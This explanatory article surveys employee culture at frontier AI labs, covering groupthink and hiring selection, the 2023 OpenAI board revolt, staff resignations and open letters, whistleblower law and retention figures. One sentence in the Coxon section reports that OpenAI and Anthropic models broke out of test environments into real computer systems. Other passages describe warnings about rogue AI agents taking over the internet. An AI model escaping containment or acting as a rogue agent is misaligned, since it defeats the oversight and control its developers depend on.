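OpenAI's leaders now want common limits so that no lab has to wait while others go ahead. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. At each agreed threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further.

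According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI argued in a company post that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground, and described its own pause in training as a competitive disadvantage. It has also published how its perplexity scores changed over time, which rivals can compare with their own. But a model can predict text well without being dangerous, so labs would need other tests too. Competitors who agree to limit their products may also face antitrust problems. OpenAI has not yet proposed an exact threshold or said how a developer would pass the first check, which would assess how well people can monitor a model.

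## How life inside the companies is described

Employees see test results, computing budgets and release decisions that outsiders cannot check. Whether a lab keeps a promise to delay an unsafe model therefore depends partly on its staff noticing the danger and being willing to say so. Leaders influence whether staff do this through the people they hire and what they tell them. Accounts from inside the labs often describe striking agreement among employees, who may share the same beliefs or may be keeping doubts to themselves.

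### Groupthink and selection

Groupthink is a group's tendency to suppress doubt to preserve agreement. The psychologist Irving Janis introduced the term in 1971, after studying how American officials blundered into the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba and other disasters. In *Groupthink*, Janis describes eight symptoms: an illusion of invulnerability, explaining away warnings, unquestioned belief in the group's own morality, stereotyped views of opponents, pressure on doubters, self-censorship, an illusion that everyone agrees, and "mindguards", members who shield the group from unwelcome information.

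Janis distinguished groupthink from fear of punishment. He argued that members absorb the group's norms so thoroughly that they talk themselves out of their own objections. He also described "domesticated" dissenters around President Lyndon Johnson. Their colleagues tolerated them as long as they didn't take their doubts to outsiders or challenge the assumptions behind earlier decisions. People at a company could therefore argue constantly about details and still suffer from groupthink.

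The evidence for groupthink theory is weak. *Groupthink* (Aldag, 2022) cites an experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two, and seven were statistically significant in the opposite direction. Other research found more dissent and less self-censorship in close-knit groups, perhaps because people feel safer disagreeing with colleagues they like. Before diagnosing groupthink, Janis wanted to see nearly all the symptoms, the conditions that produce them and the poor decision-making that follows, so two or three symptoms at an AI lab would not be enough.

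Benjamin Schneider's attraction–selection–attrition model offers a simpler explanation for agreement. First, as *A conceptual model of mindful organizing for effective safety and crisis management* summarises it, people are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them. Organisations then choose among the applicants. Employees who differ greatly from their colleagues run into conflicts and have to decide whether to leave, according to *How to Keep Sustainable Development Between Enterprises and Employees?*.

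These steps can add up quickly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 qualified people believe AI could cause a catastrophe. If 30% of the believers and 10% of the others apply to a lab, it gets 60 applications from believers and 80 from others. If it hires half of the believers who apply and a quarter of the other applicants, it has 30 believers and 20 others. If three believers and six others then leave in the first year, believers make up 66% of the remaining staff, compared with 20% of the original pool, though nobody has changed their mind or hidden a doubt.

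| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | New hires already hold the belief, and doubters leave sooner | New hires think much like those at other labs, and doubters stay as long as believers |
| Groupthink | Doubts fade after people join, without new evidence, and the company ignores warnings | Staff challenge basic assumptions, and leaders sometimes change course as a result |
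| Fear of speaking | Staff express more doubt in anonymous surveys than in meetings | Anonymous and public answers match |

More than one explanation can be true of the same company. An anonymous survey can't rule out groupthink, because people who have talked themselves out of an objection won't report it.

### Hiring for belief at Anthropic

Anthropic has always held a "culture interview", according to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) reports that every candidate now goes through one. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety measures that might reduce revenue. Interviewers work from suggested questions, which could explain the difference. They also ask about a moral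 dilemma the candidate has faced.

This is direct evidence of selection, but the question may be a poor test of belief. Mills notes that some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching, and a coached candidate can easily guess what the interviewer hopes to hear. A mercenary can give that answer as easily as a believer. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted to the interviewer that they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer. One anonymous post is weak evidence, but it illustrates how such a question could favour applicants who hide their doubts.

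Dario Amodei also asks new hires who chose Anthropic because of one of its policies to tell the companies they turned down why. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes him saying that after this has happened five times, "the other company gets really sick of it" and builds a team to do the same. Amodei aims to improve rivals' policies. The practice may also make recruits more attached to their choice, as explaining a choice to others often does, though nobody appears to have tested this at Anthropic.

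Owning shares could make employees reluctant to delay a model, and may also affect whether they speak up. An estimated 598 employees other than the founders, about one in nine of the workforce, became worth more than $100 million when Anthropic listed, according to Fore. That much money can make it easier to resign or to annoy a manager. But anyone who keeps the shares has a reason not to say anything that would lower their price.

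### Talks, vocabulary and secrecy

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he spent a third of his time, maybe 40%, making sure Anthropic's culture was good. Every two weeks he speaks to the whole company for an hour about models, products, competitors and geopolitics, working from a three- or four-page document, and then takes questions. Staff call the talk a "Dario Vision Quest", a name he tried to resist because it sounded as if he were taking peyote. He also writes often in his own Slack channel, partly in response to concerns that employees raise in internal surveys.

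Amodei said he wanted a reputation for telling staff the truth and avoiding "corpo speak". In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez compares this with the "radical transparency" of Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater. Dalio encouraged employees to criticise even senior colleagues, though some of his critics think such bluntness can make people more guarded. The comparison is only partly apt, because a leader who speaks frankly to thousands of people may not hear frank answers from them.

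The *Washington Post* interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with Anthropic's ethos, including several current and former employees, for an article in November 2026. According to passages on Slashdot, staff treat it as obvious that AI will inevitably surpass humans, that the United States must limit China's AI development, and that Claude might be conscious. Employees call themselves "Ants". A former employee who left in 2026 summed up the prevailing attitude to influence as "because we're doing it responsibly, it's responsible to acquire more power".

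That is close to what Janis meant by belief in a group's own morality. But the words are a critic's summary of what colleagues think, and the *Post*'s sources may have been more willing to talk because they were unhappy. They spoke anonymously to avoid retaliation from the company, which suggests that at least some of them feared it, whether or not the fear was justified.

In his interview with Patel, Amodei described employees as being "on the same page about the mission" while debating how best to accomplish it. Janis's domesticated dissenters could also argue about methods, but every organisation takes some purpose for granted, as hospitals do with treating the sick. It matters more whether Anthropic's staff can question the strategy of building the most powerful models in order to make them safe. Amodei has at least said publicly that the strategy depends on evidence. In a November post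 that Fore quotes, he wrote that he believes AI can be built safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

Amodei has been much less open with people outside his own circle. According to 凤凰网, when he worked at OpenAI he wrote memos on a computer with no network connection and handed colleagues printed copies. While OpenAI was still encouraging staff to share research, he pushed for reviews of "information hazards", meaning findings that could be dangerous if they spread, and made many of his team's code libraries and Slack channels private. Such secrecy can contain dangerous knowledge, but it also leaves fewer people able to spot mistakes.

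### Ivan Vendrov's months at Anthropic

The most detailed first-person account of Anthropic's early years is Ivan Vendrov's *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (2026). Vendrov, who held a junior role at the company, covers October 2022 to May 2023. He warns that he is writing mostly from memory, gives the gist of conversations, and has changed some personal details. He also says the memoir favours emotionally intense moments, partly because they were easier to remember and partly because sharing them didn't break the spirit of his confidentiality agreements. He does not claim to know what Anthropic is like today.

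A recruiter asked Vendrov whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. It was a little unclear to him whether the job depended on agreeing, but he agreed. The office had about 40 people at the time. At lunch one day, someone said they were all there because they were worried about existential risk. A colleague replied that some people were there because the technology was cool. After an awkward pause, the conversation moved on.

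By November Vendrov doubted both the commercial work, such as automating customer support, and the alignment research. He writes that he set his doubts aside because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders were "very responsive to criticism", and he knew he tended to like his own theories too much. In December he still felt the company was not doing what mattered, but he couldn't win any of the debates and decided he needed better arguments.

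Vendrov's self-censorship is the closest thing in the accounts of Anthropic to groupthink as Janis defined it. Nobody threatened him, and he censored himself because he respected the people around him. But a reasonable junior employee might do the same when cleverer or better-informed colleagues disagree. An outsider can't tell which it was without knowing who was right.

The memoir also shows senior people criticising the company in front of everyone. After Anthropic brought in a sushi chef one evening, a co-founder wrote on Slack that this set the wrong tone and that he would have preferred rice and beans. He was arguing that the company should live up to its shared ideals, which is safer than questioning them. When Vendrov told his manager that he wasn't getting to work on projects he believed in, the manager advised him to work longer hours so that he could do those too.

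### Growth and the break with safety advocates

Anthropic had about 2,500 employees when Amodei spoke to Patel in February 2026 and 5,300 when it listed in November. If both counts are right, more than half of the staff had been there for less than a year. These newer employees had less time to absorb the company's norms, and they joined when its shares were a much more obvious attraction. Mills reports that Amodei has questioned whether newer staff are joining for the right reasons.

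Drawing on interviews with three former employees and two other people who know the company, Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that growth has sometimes made it hard for Anthropic to stay focused on safety. Most of its early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Some prominent figures in AI safety have turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said that many researchers he knows consider it the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build ever more powerful AI.

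A spokesperson answered that Anthropic had tried to show a company could build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that it remained "true to our vision". That statement doesn't address whether growth has weakened the culture. The split shows that staff can easily find serious objections to Anthropic's strategy from people who share their concerns.

The accounts contain several of Janis's symptoms, including self-censorship, moral confidence and some stereotyping of opponents. In his leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's employees "gullible". Other symptoms are missing, since a company whose chief executive talks constantly about catastrophe hardly has an illusion of invulnerability, and none of the accounts describes a mindguard. The evidence for selection is considerably stronger, because Anthropic openly practises it.

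### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, including the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Sam Altman. By Monday, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and most of OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned to the company within days.

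More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed, but they had money at stake, so the signatures may not reflect loyalty alone. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the sale would probably have failed if the company had collapsed. Signing was also less risky than it looked, because Microsoft's chief technology officer had promised to match employees' pay.

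Employees also faced social pressure. That December, *Business Insider* cited a current employee as saying that many colleagues had felt pressured to sign and that nobody had wanted to work for Microsoft. Helen Toner, who had her own decision to defend as one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in May 2024 that staff had been led to believe OpenAI would be destroyed unless he returned. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement.

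The percentage of employees who signed the letter doesn't show why they signed. They could have done so because they admired Altman, wanted to sell shares, or feared being among the few whose names were missing. A secret ballot might have shown how many people had each motive, but nobody held one.

In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He said he had not shown it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the problems disappear, and that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his material came from another executive, Mira Murati, and he acknowledged that he had not checked some of it with the people involved.

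Sutskever knew he had doubts and deliberately hid them, so this was suppressed doubt at the top of the company rather than groupthink. He also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way. Even a co-founder can badly misjudge what others believe when people conceal their opinions.

### Conviction and speed at OpenAI

Like Anthropic, OpenAI has asked its employees to believe in a mission, and it has its own rituals and vocabulary. Karen Hao reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2020 that OpenAI, in its guidance on pay levels, expected staff to understand and "internalize" its charter, a statement of the company's purpose and principles. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2023 that Sutskever had led employees at a holiday party in chanting "Feel the AGI!" (AGI is AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across the board). At a meeting of OpenAI's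 leaders, he had also burned a wooden effigy representing an AI with bad goals.

The engineer Calvin French-Owen described a more ordinary workplace in *Reflections on OpenAI*, an essay he published in July 2025. He had joined OpenAI in May 2024, helped build the coding tool Codex and left shortly before writing the essay. He said he left without any personal quarrel. While he was there, the company grew from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000. Teams started projects without waiting for permission, several groups sometimes built the same thing, and leaders could change direction quickly. When he first asked about the plan for the next quarter, he learned there wasn't one. His team built and launched Codex in seven weeks, often working late nights and weekends.

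French-Owen found OpenAI's leaders visible and active on Slack, but he also found the company secretive. He could not tell people in detail what he was working on, and Slack permissions limited what employees could see. Yet he regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before anyone announced it internally. He thought the company paid close attention to posts on X.

He thought more people worked on safety than outsiders might assume. They focused more on practical problems such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons than on the possibility that AI might seek power. He wished OpenAI would publish more of this work. Jan Leike, who had co-led the superalignment team, had been more critical. When he resigned, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (quoted in Goldman, 2026).

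The two men had different experiences of the company. Leike left the month French-Owen arrived. Leike had been asking for computing power, whereas French-Owen was building a product that the leadership wanted. Leike then joined Anthropic. French-Owen had already founded a successful company, so he could probably speak up more easily than most new employees.

After *The New Yorker*'s investigation in April 2026, Altman admitted that he was conflict-averse. This fits Sutskever's description of an organisation where people bypassed the chief executive instead of raising disputes with him. But the former colleagues who criticised Altman in the article are not a random sample. Other OpenAI employees have disagreed with the company openly; for example, many signed open letters supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon.

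The history of both companies fits Schneider's model well. Nolan reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders did not take safety seriously enough and could not be trusted with such a powerful technology. Leike later left OpenAI for Anthropic too. When worried people move from one company to another, worry becomes less common at the first and more common at the second, even if nobody changes their mind.

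The split had both principled and personal causes. The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* summarises an investigation by Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer. She found plenty of evidence that the founders had real concerns about safety, but she also found personal slights and power struggles, especially between Dario Amodei and Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. According to To Vima, Brockman was a friend of Dario's sister Daniela, used to visit the house the siblings shared, and had tried to recruit Dario in 2015.

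### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

At Google DeepMind, the best-documented complaints concern limits on publishing research and joining competitors. In an April 2025 *Financial Times* article, seven current and former researchers described stricter reviews of research papers, including a six-month wait before publishing "strategic" work on generative AI. That month, *Business Insider* reported that some staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from joining a competitor for up to a year after leaving, on full pay. Google said it used such terms selectively. A year away can badly damage a career in a field that changes every few months.

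Accounts of Meta describe a company with too little shared belief. Tijmen Blankevoort, a researcher who was leaving the company, wrote in a 2025 internal essay that a culture of fear had spread through its AI group and that most people there didn't know what their mission was. *The Information*, which reported on the essay, said Meta's leaders had contacted him afterwards and reacted positively. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the company had "fudged" some test results for its Llama 4 models. He also called Alexandr Wang, who had become his boss, inexperienced. LeCun was by then running his own AI company.

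The evidence on xAI is thinner and more worrying. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, said in February 2025 that he had resigned after the company told him to delete a post on X or lose his job. The post ranked AI models by coding ability and put the forthcoming Grok 3 below some of OpenAI's. A year later, two former employees told *The Verge* that xAI had neglected safety, and one called it "a dead org". Musk replied that safety was everybody's job and did not need a separate department. Three former employees can't describe a whole company, but De Kraker had only expressed a mild opinion in public, and few people who saw his case would risk raising a more serious doubt.

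### Is "cult" the right word?

Several people have compared Anthropic to a religion or a cult. In an opinion article, *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) argues that the staff's belief in their own virtue has led them to "cult-like and even explicitly religious places". One investor called Amodei more a religious leader than a chief executive, according to 凤凰网. According to Slashdot, an Anthropic hiring manager texted an unsuccessful candidate that the culture interview was a bit of an "are you ready for the cult" interview.

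The text may show healthy distance, because people who can laugh at their employer's intensity have noticed it. Janis, however, considered laughing together at a warning a typical symptom of groupthink. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) himself warns against approaching AI's risks "in a quasi-religious way".

Whether members can leave, disagree and hear from outsiders is a more useful test of a cult than intense belief, a charismatic leader or a private vocabulary. Those traits are not enough to make a cult, because armies, political campaigns and many start-ups have them too.

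People can leave both Anthropic and OpenAI, and rivals compete to hire them. The main restriction has been on what they could say afterwards. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Vox* revealed the practice, Altman said he was embarrassed by it, and OpenAI released former staff from the promise. Two months later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of his company's severance agreements had included similar promises and said it would not enforce them. OpenAI's version was much harsher because people could lose shares they already owned.

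Dissent is harder to judge, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI resembles a group that expels anyone who disagrees. Amodei takes questions from the whole company, and Vendrov found his leaders open to criticism, but some former employees still fear retaliation. At OpenAI, staff defied their board in 2023, though the chief scientist had hidden his objections to Altman for a year.

Employees at both companies can easily get outside information. They live in ordinary cities, read hostile articles about themselves and have friends at rival labs. Confidentiality rules restrict what they can tell outsiders far more than what they can learn, so an employee with a private worry may struggle to get an independent opinion on it.

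By these tests, "cult" is a poor description of either company. The word also draws attention to the strangest habits, such as the chants and vision quests, which are probably harmless. A lab with no rituals could still release a dangerous model if each employee with doubts assumed they were the only one.

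## Staff dissent and outside assessments of company culture

Employees with private doubts often learn how many colleagues share them only when someone speaks publicly. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have publicly voiced doubts several times since 2024. But the people who speak out are never a random sample, so outsiders also judge a company's culture from surveys, job changes and inspections, which also have faults.

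### OpenAI's exit terms and the 2024 letter

When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, even though he expected to lose shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. The agreement also forbade signatories to reveal that it existed. Until *Vox* exposed it that May, outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees were silent because they were content or because they had signed.

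Altman said he had not known that OpenAI could take back vested shares, which employees have fully earned. *Vox* then published company documents with his signature that gave OpenAI this power, though he may not have read them closely. OpenAI said it had never used the power, and Kokotajlo kept his shares, but the threat of losing shares can keep people silent even if the company never acts on it.

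On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about the dangers of advanced AI, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the AI risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies to:

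- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk
- give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts
- allow open criticism, as long as it protects trade secrets
- not punish people who go public after other channels have failed.

Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. That October, Anthropic wrote into its scaling policy that it would not use non-disparagement terms in ways that discouraged people from raising safety concerns publicly.

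*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed another letter in July 2026, asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Staff may have become less afraid since the first letter, which had 13 signatories, but the second was also much safer to sign because it didn't criticise employers and its signatories included Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

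### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused both of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives".

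Coxon wrote that people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who express this fear privately choose more sensible-sounding words for the press. *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) summarised his criticism of Anthropic's culture, which was that the company believes it is the only responsible lab and so races to beat other labs. He thought a solution might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

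Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but warned that a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead.

He resigned from Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares vested. Giving up those shares is evidence that he meant what he wrote. He still owned OpenAI shares, but a ban on improving models would presumably lower their value too. His resignation is weaker evidence that he was right, since his job was to make models more capable, not to study how they might escape control.

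In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) similarly valued the posts as evidence of what people at the two labs think, but considered some of Coxon's claims speculative and outside his expertise. Marcus also defended Coxon against false claims, possibly from an AI-generated profile, about how long he had worked at Anthropic.

### What his colleagues agreed with

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within hours that "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. He called the risk from current models "low", according to The New Indian Express' *'AI could kill us by decade-end'* (2026).

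Two of Hubinger's colleagues also backed Coxon. Joe Benton called his account "broadly accurate". Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned, as VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

Other staff, including some at other labs, also expressed support. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected posts by nine people, including Coxon. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Coxon's view was common among her peers. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI gave no probability of extinction but called the current pace "frankly terrifying". Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would give up all his equity for a 1% better chance of survival.

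These people did not all endorse the same claim. Coxon wrote about the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. Hubinger also at least implicitly rejected the charge that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly.

### How leaders, rivals and investors responded

On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown in AI development. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reported that the essay warned of swarms of rogue AI agents taking over the internet in as little as six months. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob [Coxon] much more than I disagree with him." *I Agree With Jacob*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), compared the two men's proposals and found that they agreed on the danger but not on the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban, whereas Amodei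 wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

Anthropic said in an official statement that it had some of the industry's strongest safeguards. OpenAI declined to comment to several news outlets, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution".

Musk dismissed Coxon's warning as a "psy-op" (psychological operation), according to Huxiu's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026). The charge was odd, since Musk has himself warned about AI for more than a decade, and he also competes with both companies. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Pentagon rejected the warning too. Serazio's opinion article *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) repeated the charge that extinction warnings double as advertising, but that motive is less plausible for Coxon, who had just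 given up his shares.

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn about 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that Sharma was one of several people working on safeguards who left that month. paddo attributes the larger audience for Coxon's post to the colleagues who confirmed its claims. Another likely reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had both admitted that summer that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted.

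The resignation came while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* reported that the warning had reached Wall Street and could complicate the sale. Ten weeks later, Anthropic completed the largest IPO on record.

Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks*, wrote that Anthropic had reportedly hoped for a valuation of up to $2 trillion but settled for $1.5 trillion as public support for AI fell around the midterm elections. Coxon may have contributed to that fall in support, but nobody can separate his effect from those of the elections, the hacking incidents and nervous stock investors.

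### Openness or indictment?

When current staff publicly agree with a colleague who has quit, it can look like a sign of a healthy culture. Hubinger, Marks and Benton posted under their own names shortly before a share sale that stood to make many of their colleagues rich, and their chief executive then largely sided with the man who had quit. By contrast, Benjamin De Kraker said xAI had threatened his job over a post that ranked its model below OpenAI's.

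The same posts can also look damning. If senior researchers think their industry has more than a 10% chance of killing everyone and no plan to prevent it, readers may wonder why they still work in it. Zeteo asked why they had taken so long to speak. Mowshowitz called the replies a "preference cascade", in which people who had been hiding an opinion voice it after seeing others do so. If he is right, something had discouraged Anthropic's staff from speaking earlier.

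However, Amodei had warned publicly of the danger for years, so an employee who agreed with Coxon about it was also agreeing with the chief executive. An employee would need more courage to agree that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly or should stop. The posts therefore show that staff can talk frankly about extinction, but they are much weaker evidence that staff can criticize the company's strategy.

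Both readings can be correct, because one concerns how freely people speak and the other concerns what the company does. A company could let everyone say that a project was reckless and carry on with it anyway. It would be stronger evidence of a healthy culture if an employee publicly opposed the release of a model, had a good argument, and changed the decision without losing influence.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

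US law protects some AI whistleblowers, but mostly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing to particular people. The table summarises the main statutes for the United States, Britain and the European Union.

| Law | What people can report | To whom | Important limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic AI risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers or internal investigators | Covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents |
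| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | A suspected violation of any law | Public bodies or managers | Does not cover dangers that are legal |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US) | Suspected fraud on shareholders or breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress or supervisors | Applies mainly to listed companies |
| Employment Rights Act 1996 (Britain) | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, or dangers to health and safety | Employers, regulators and, under strict conditions, the press | The worker must reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest |
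| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Employers or authorities, and the public in limited cases | Does not cover dangers that are legal |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also requires the largest developers to give these employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who reports a concern, and brief directors every quarter.

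Anthropic came under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act when it listed, while OpenAI, still private, largely falls outside it. But an SEC rule bars any company, listed or not, from using a confidentiality agreement to stop people contacting the SEC about a possible violation. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done this.

SB 53 would have given Coxon little help if he had posted his warning and tried to keep his job. He told the public rather than an official, worked on training rather than risk assessment, and described a race that was legal. The signatories of the 2024 letter had complained about the lack of protection for warnings about legal conduct. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover reports of a substantial and specific danger made to officials or managers, even if nobody had broken the law.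 Congress had not passed it by the end of 2025.

### Interviews and staff surveys

Most journalistic accounts of company culture rely on anonymous interviews, which can uncover events that a company would never announce but are poor at showing how common an experience is. Suppose 5% of Anthropic's employees are angry with the company and are ten times as likely as their colleagues to talk to a reporter. They would then make up about a third of the reporter's sources. If the company chose whom the reporter met, satisfied employees would be overrepresented instead.

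A staff survey can measure how common an opinion is more reliably than ratings on sites such as Glassdoor and Blind, because it can cover everyone, while the people who choose to post ratings may be unusually happy or unusually angry. Anyone can read those ratings, but outsiders don't see the results of Anthropic's employee surveys.

Employees may also doubt that a survey is really anonymous, especially in a small team. Researchers have a clever solution called randomised response. Each person privately tosses a coin before answering a question such as "Have you kept quiet about a serious safety concern in the past year?" Anyone who gets heads answers "yes" regardless, and anyone who gets tails answers truthfully. A "yes" then incriminates nobody, but the researcher can still estimate the total:

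share who kept quiet = (share answering "yes" − 0.5) ÷ 0.5

If 60% of 1,000 employees answer "yes", about 20% have kept quiet. The coin adds noise, so the margin of error is about six percentage points instead of two and a half. The method also misses people who have stopped noticing problems or have persuaded themselves that a problem isn't serious.

### Retention and job switching

Staff turnover looks more objective, because changing jobs takes more effort than answering a survey. But the size of each company strongly affects how many people move between them:

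moves from A to B ÷ moves from B to A = (A's staff × A's departure rate to B) ÷ (B's staff × B's departure rate to A)

Suppose company A has 4,000 employees and company B has 1,000. If 2% of each company's staff leave for the other in one year, 80 people go from A to B and 20 go from B to A. Employees of both companies were equally likely to switch. The 4-to-1 ratio, which could be reported as B winning the competition for talent, comes from the difference in company size and isn't evidence about either company's culture.

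Huxiu's admiring article *Anthropic 如何通过战略聚焦与组织文化实现爆发性增长* (2026) contains the best-known real figures on staff moves between AI companies. It reports that 8.2 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic for each one who went the other way, and that the ratio for Google DeepMind was 10.6 to 1. It presents Anthropic's sect-like culture as the company's greatest competitive strength. The figures come from a talent report that the venture capital firm SignalFire published in May 2025, so they were already a year old when the article appeared and predated most of Anthropic's growth.

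SignalFire described OpenAI's engineers as eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for OpenAI. That is true only if SignalFire adjusted for company size or the two companies had similar numbers of engineers, and OpenAI was considerably larger at the time. If OpenAI had three times as many engineers, and SignalFire's ratio of 8.2 simply compares the number of moves in each direction, OpenAI's engineers were about 2.7 times as likely to switch as Anthropic's. Google DeepMind was larger still, so size could explain even more of its ratio with Anthropic.

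A ratio also doesn't show how many people moved. A ratio of 8.2 to 1 could mean that 820 people moved one way and 100 the other, or 41 and 5. In the second case, three more people leaving Anthropic would cut the ratio to about 5 to 1.

Even a correct comparison of departure rates would not show how much of the difference was due to culture. A fast-growing company has more vacancies to fill, and engineers may expect its shares to rise further. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and could recruit people they already knew. Some engineers presumably moved because they trusted Anthropic more, as Leike's move suggests, but SignalFire counted job changes without recording the reasons for them.

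SignalFire also found that 80% of the employees Anthropic hired between 2021 and 2023 were still there two years later, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. This measure doesn't depend directly on company size, but people can stay for reasons unrelated to a good culture. Some of DeepMind's British staff faced up to a year out of the field before they could join a competitor, and employees with unvested shares lose money by leaving.

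High retention isn't always good for safety either, because the most worried employees may be staying and saying nothing instead of resigning in protest. Exit interviews by an independent organisation would help to show which is happening, provided that people leaving were free to speak.

### The AI Safety Index and published policies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, publishes an AI Safety Index in which independent experts grade the leading developers. For the December 2025 edition, the experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and xAI, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and the Chinese lab Z.ai got grades in the D range.

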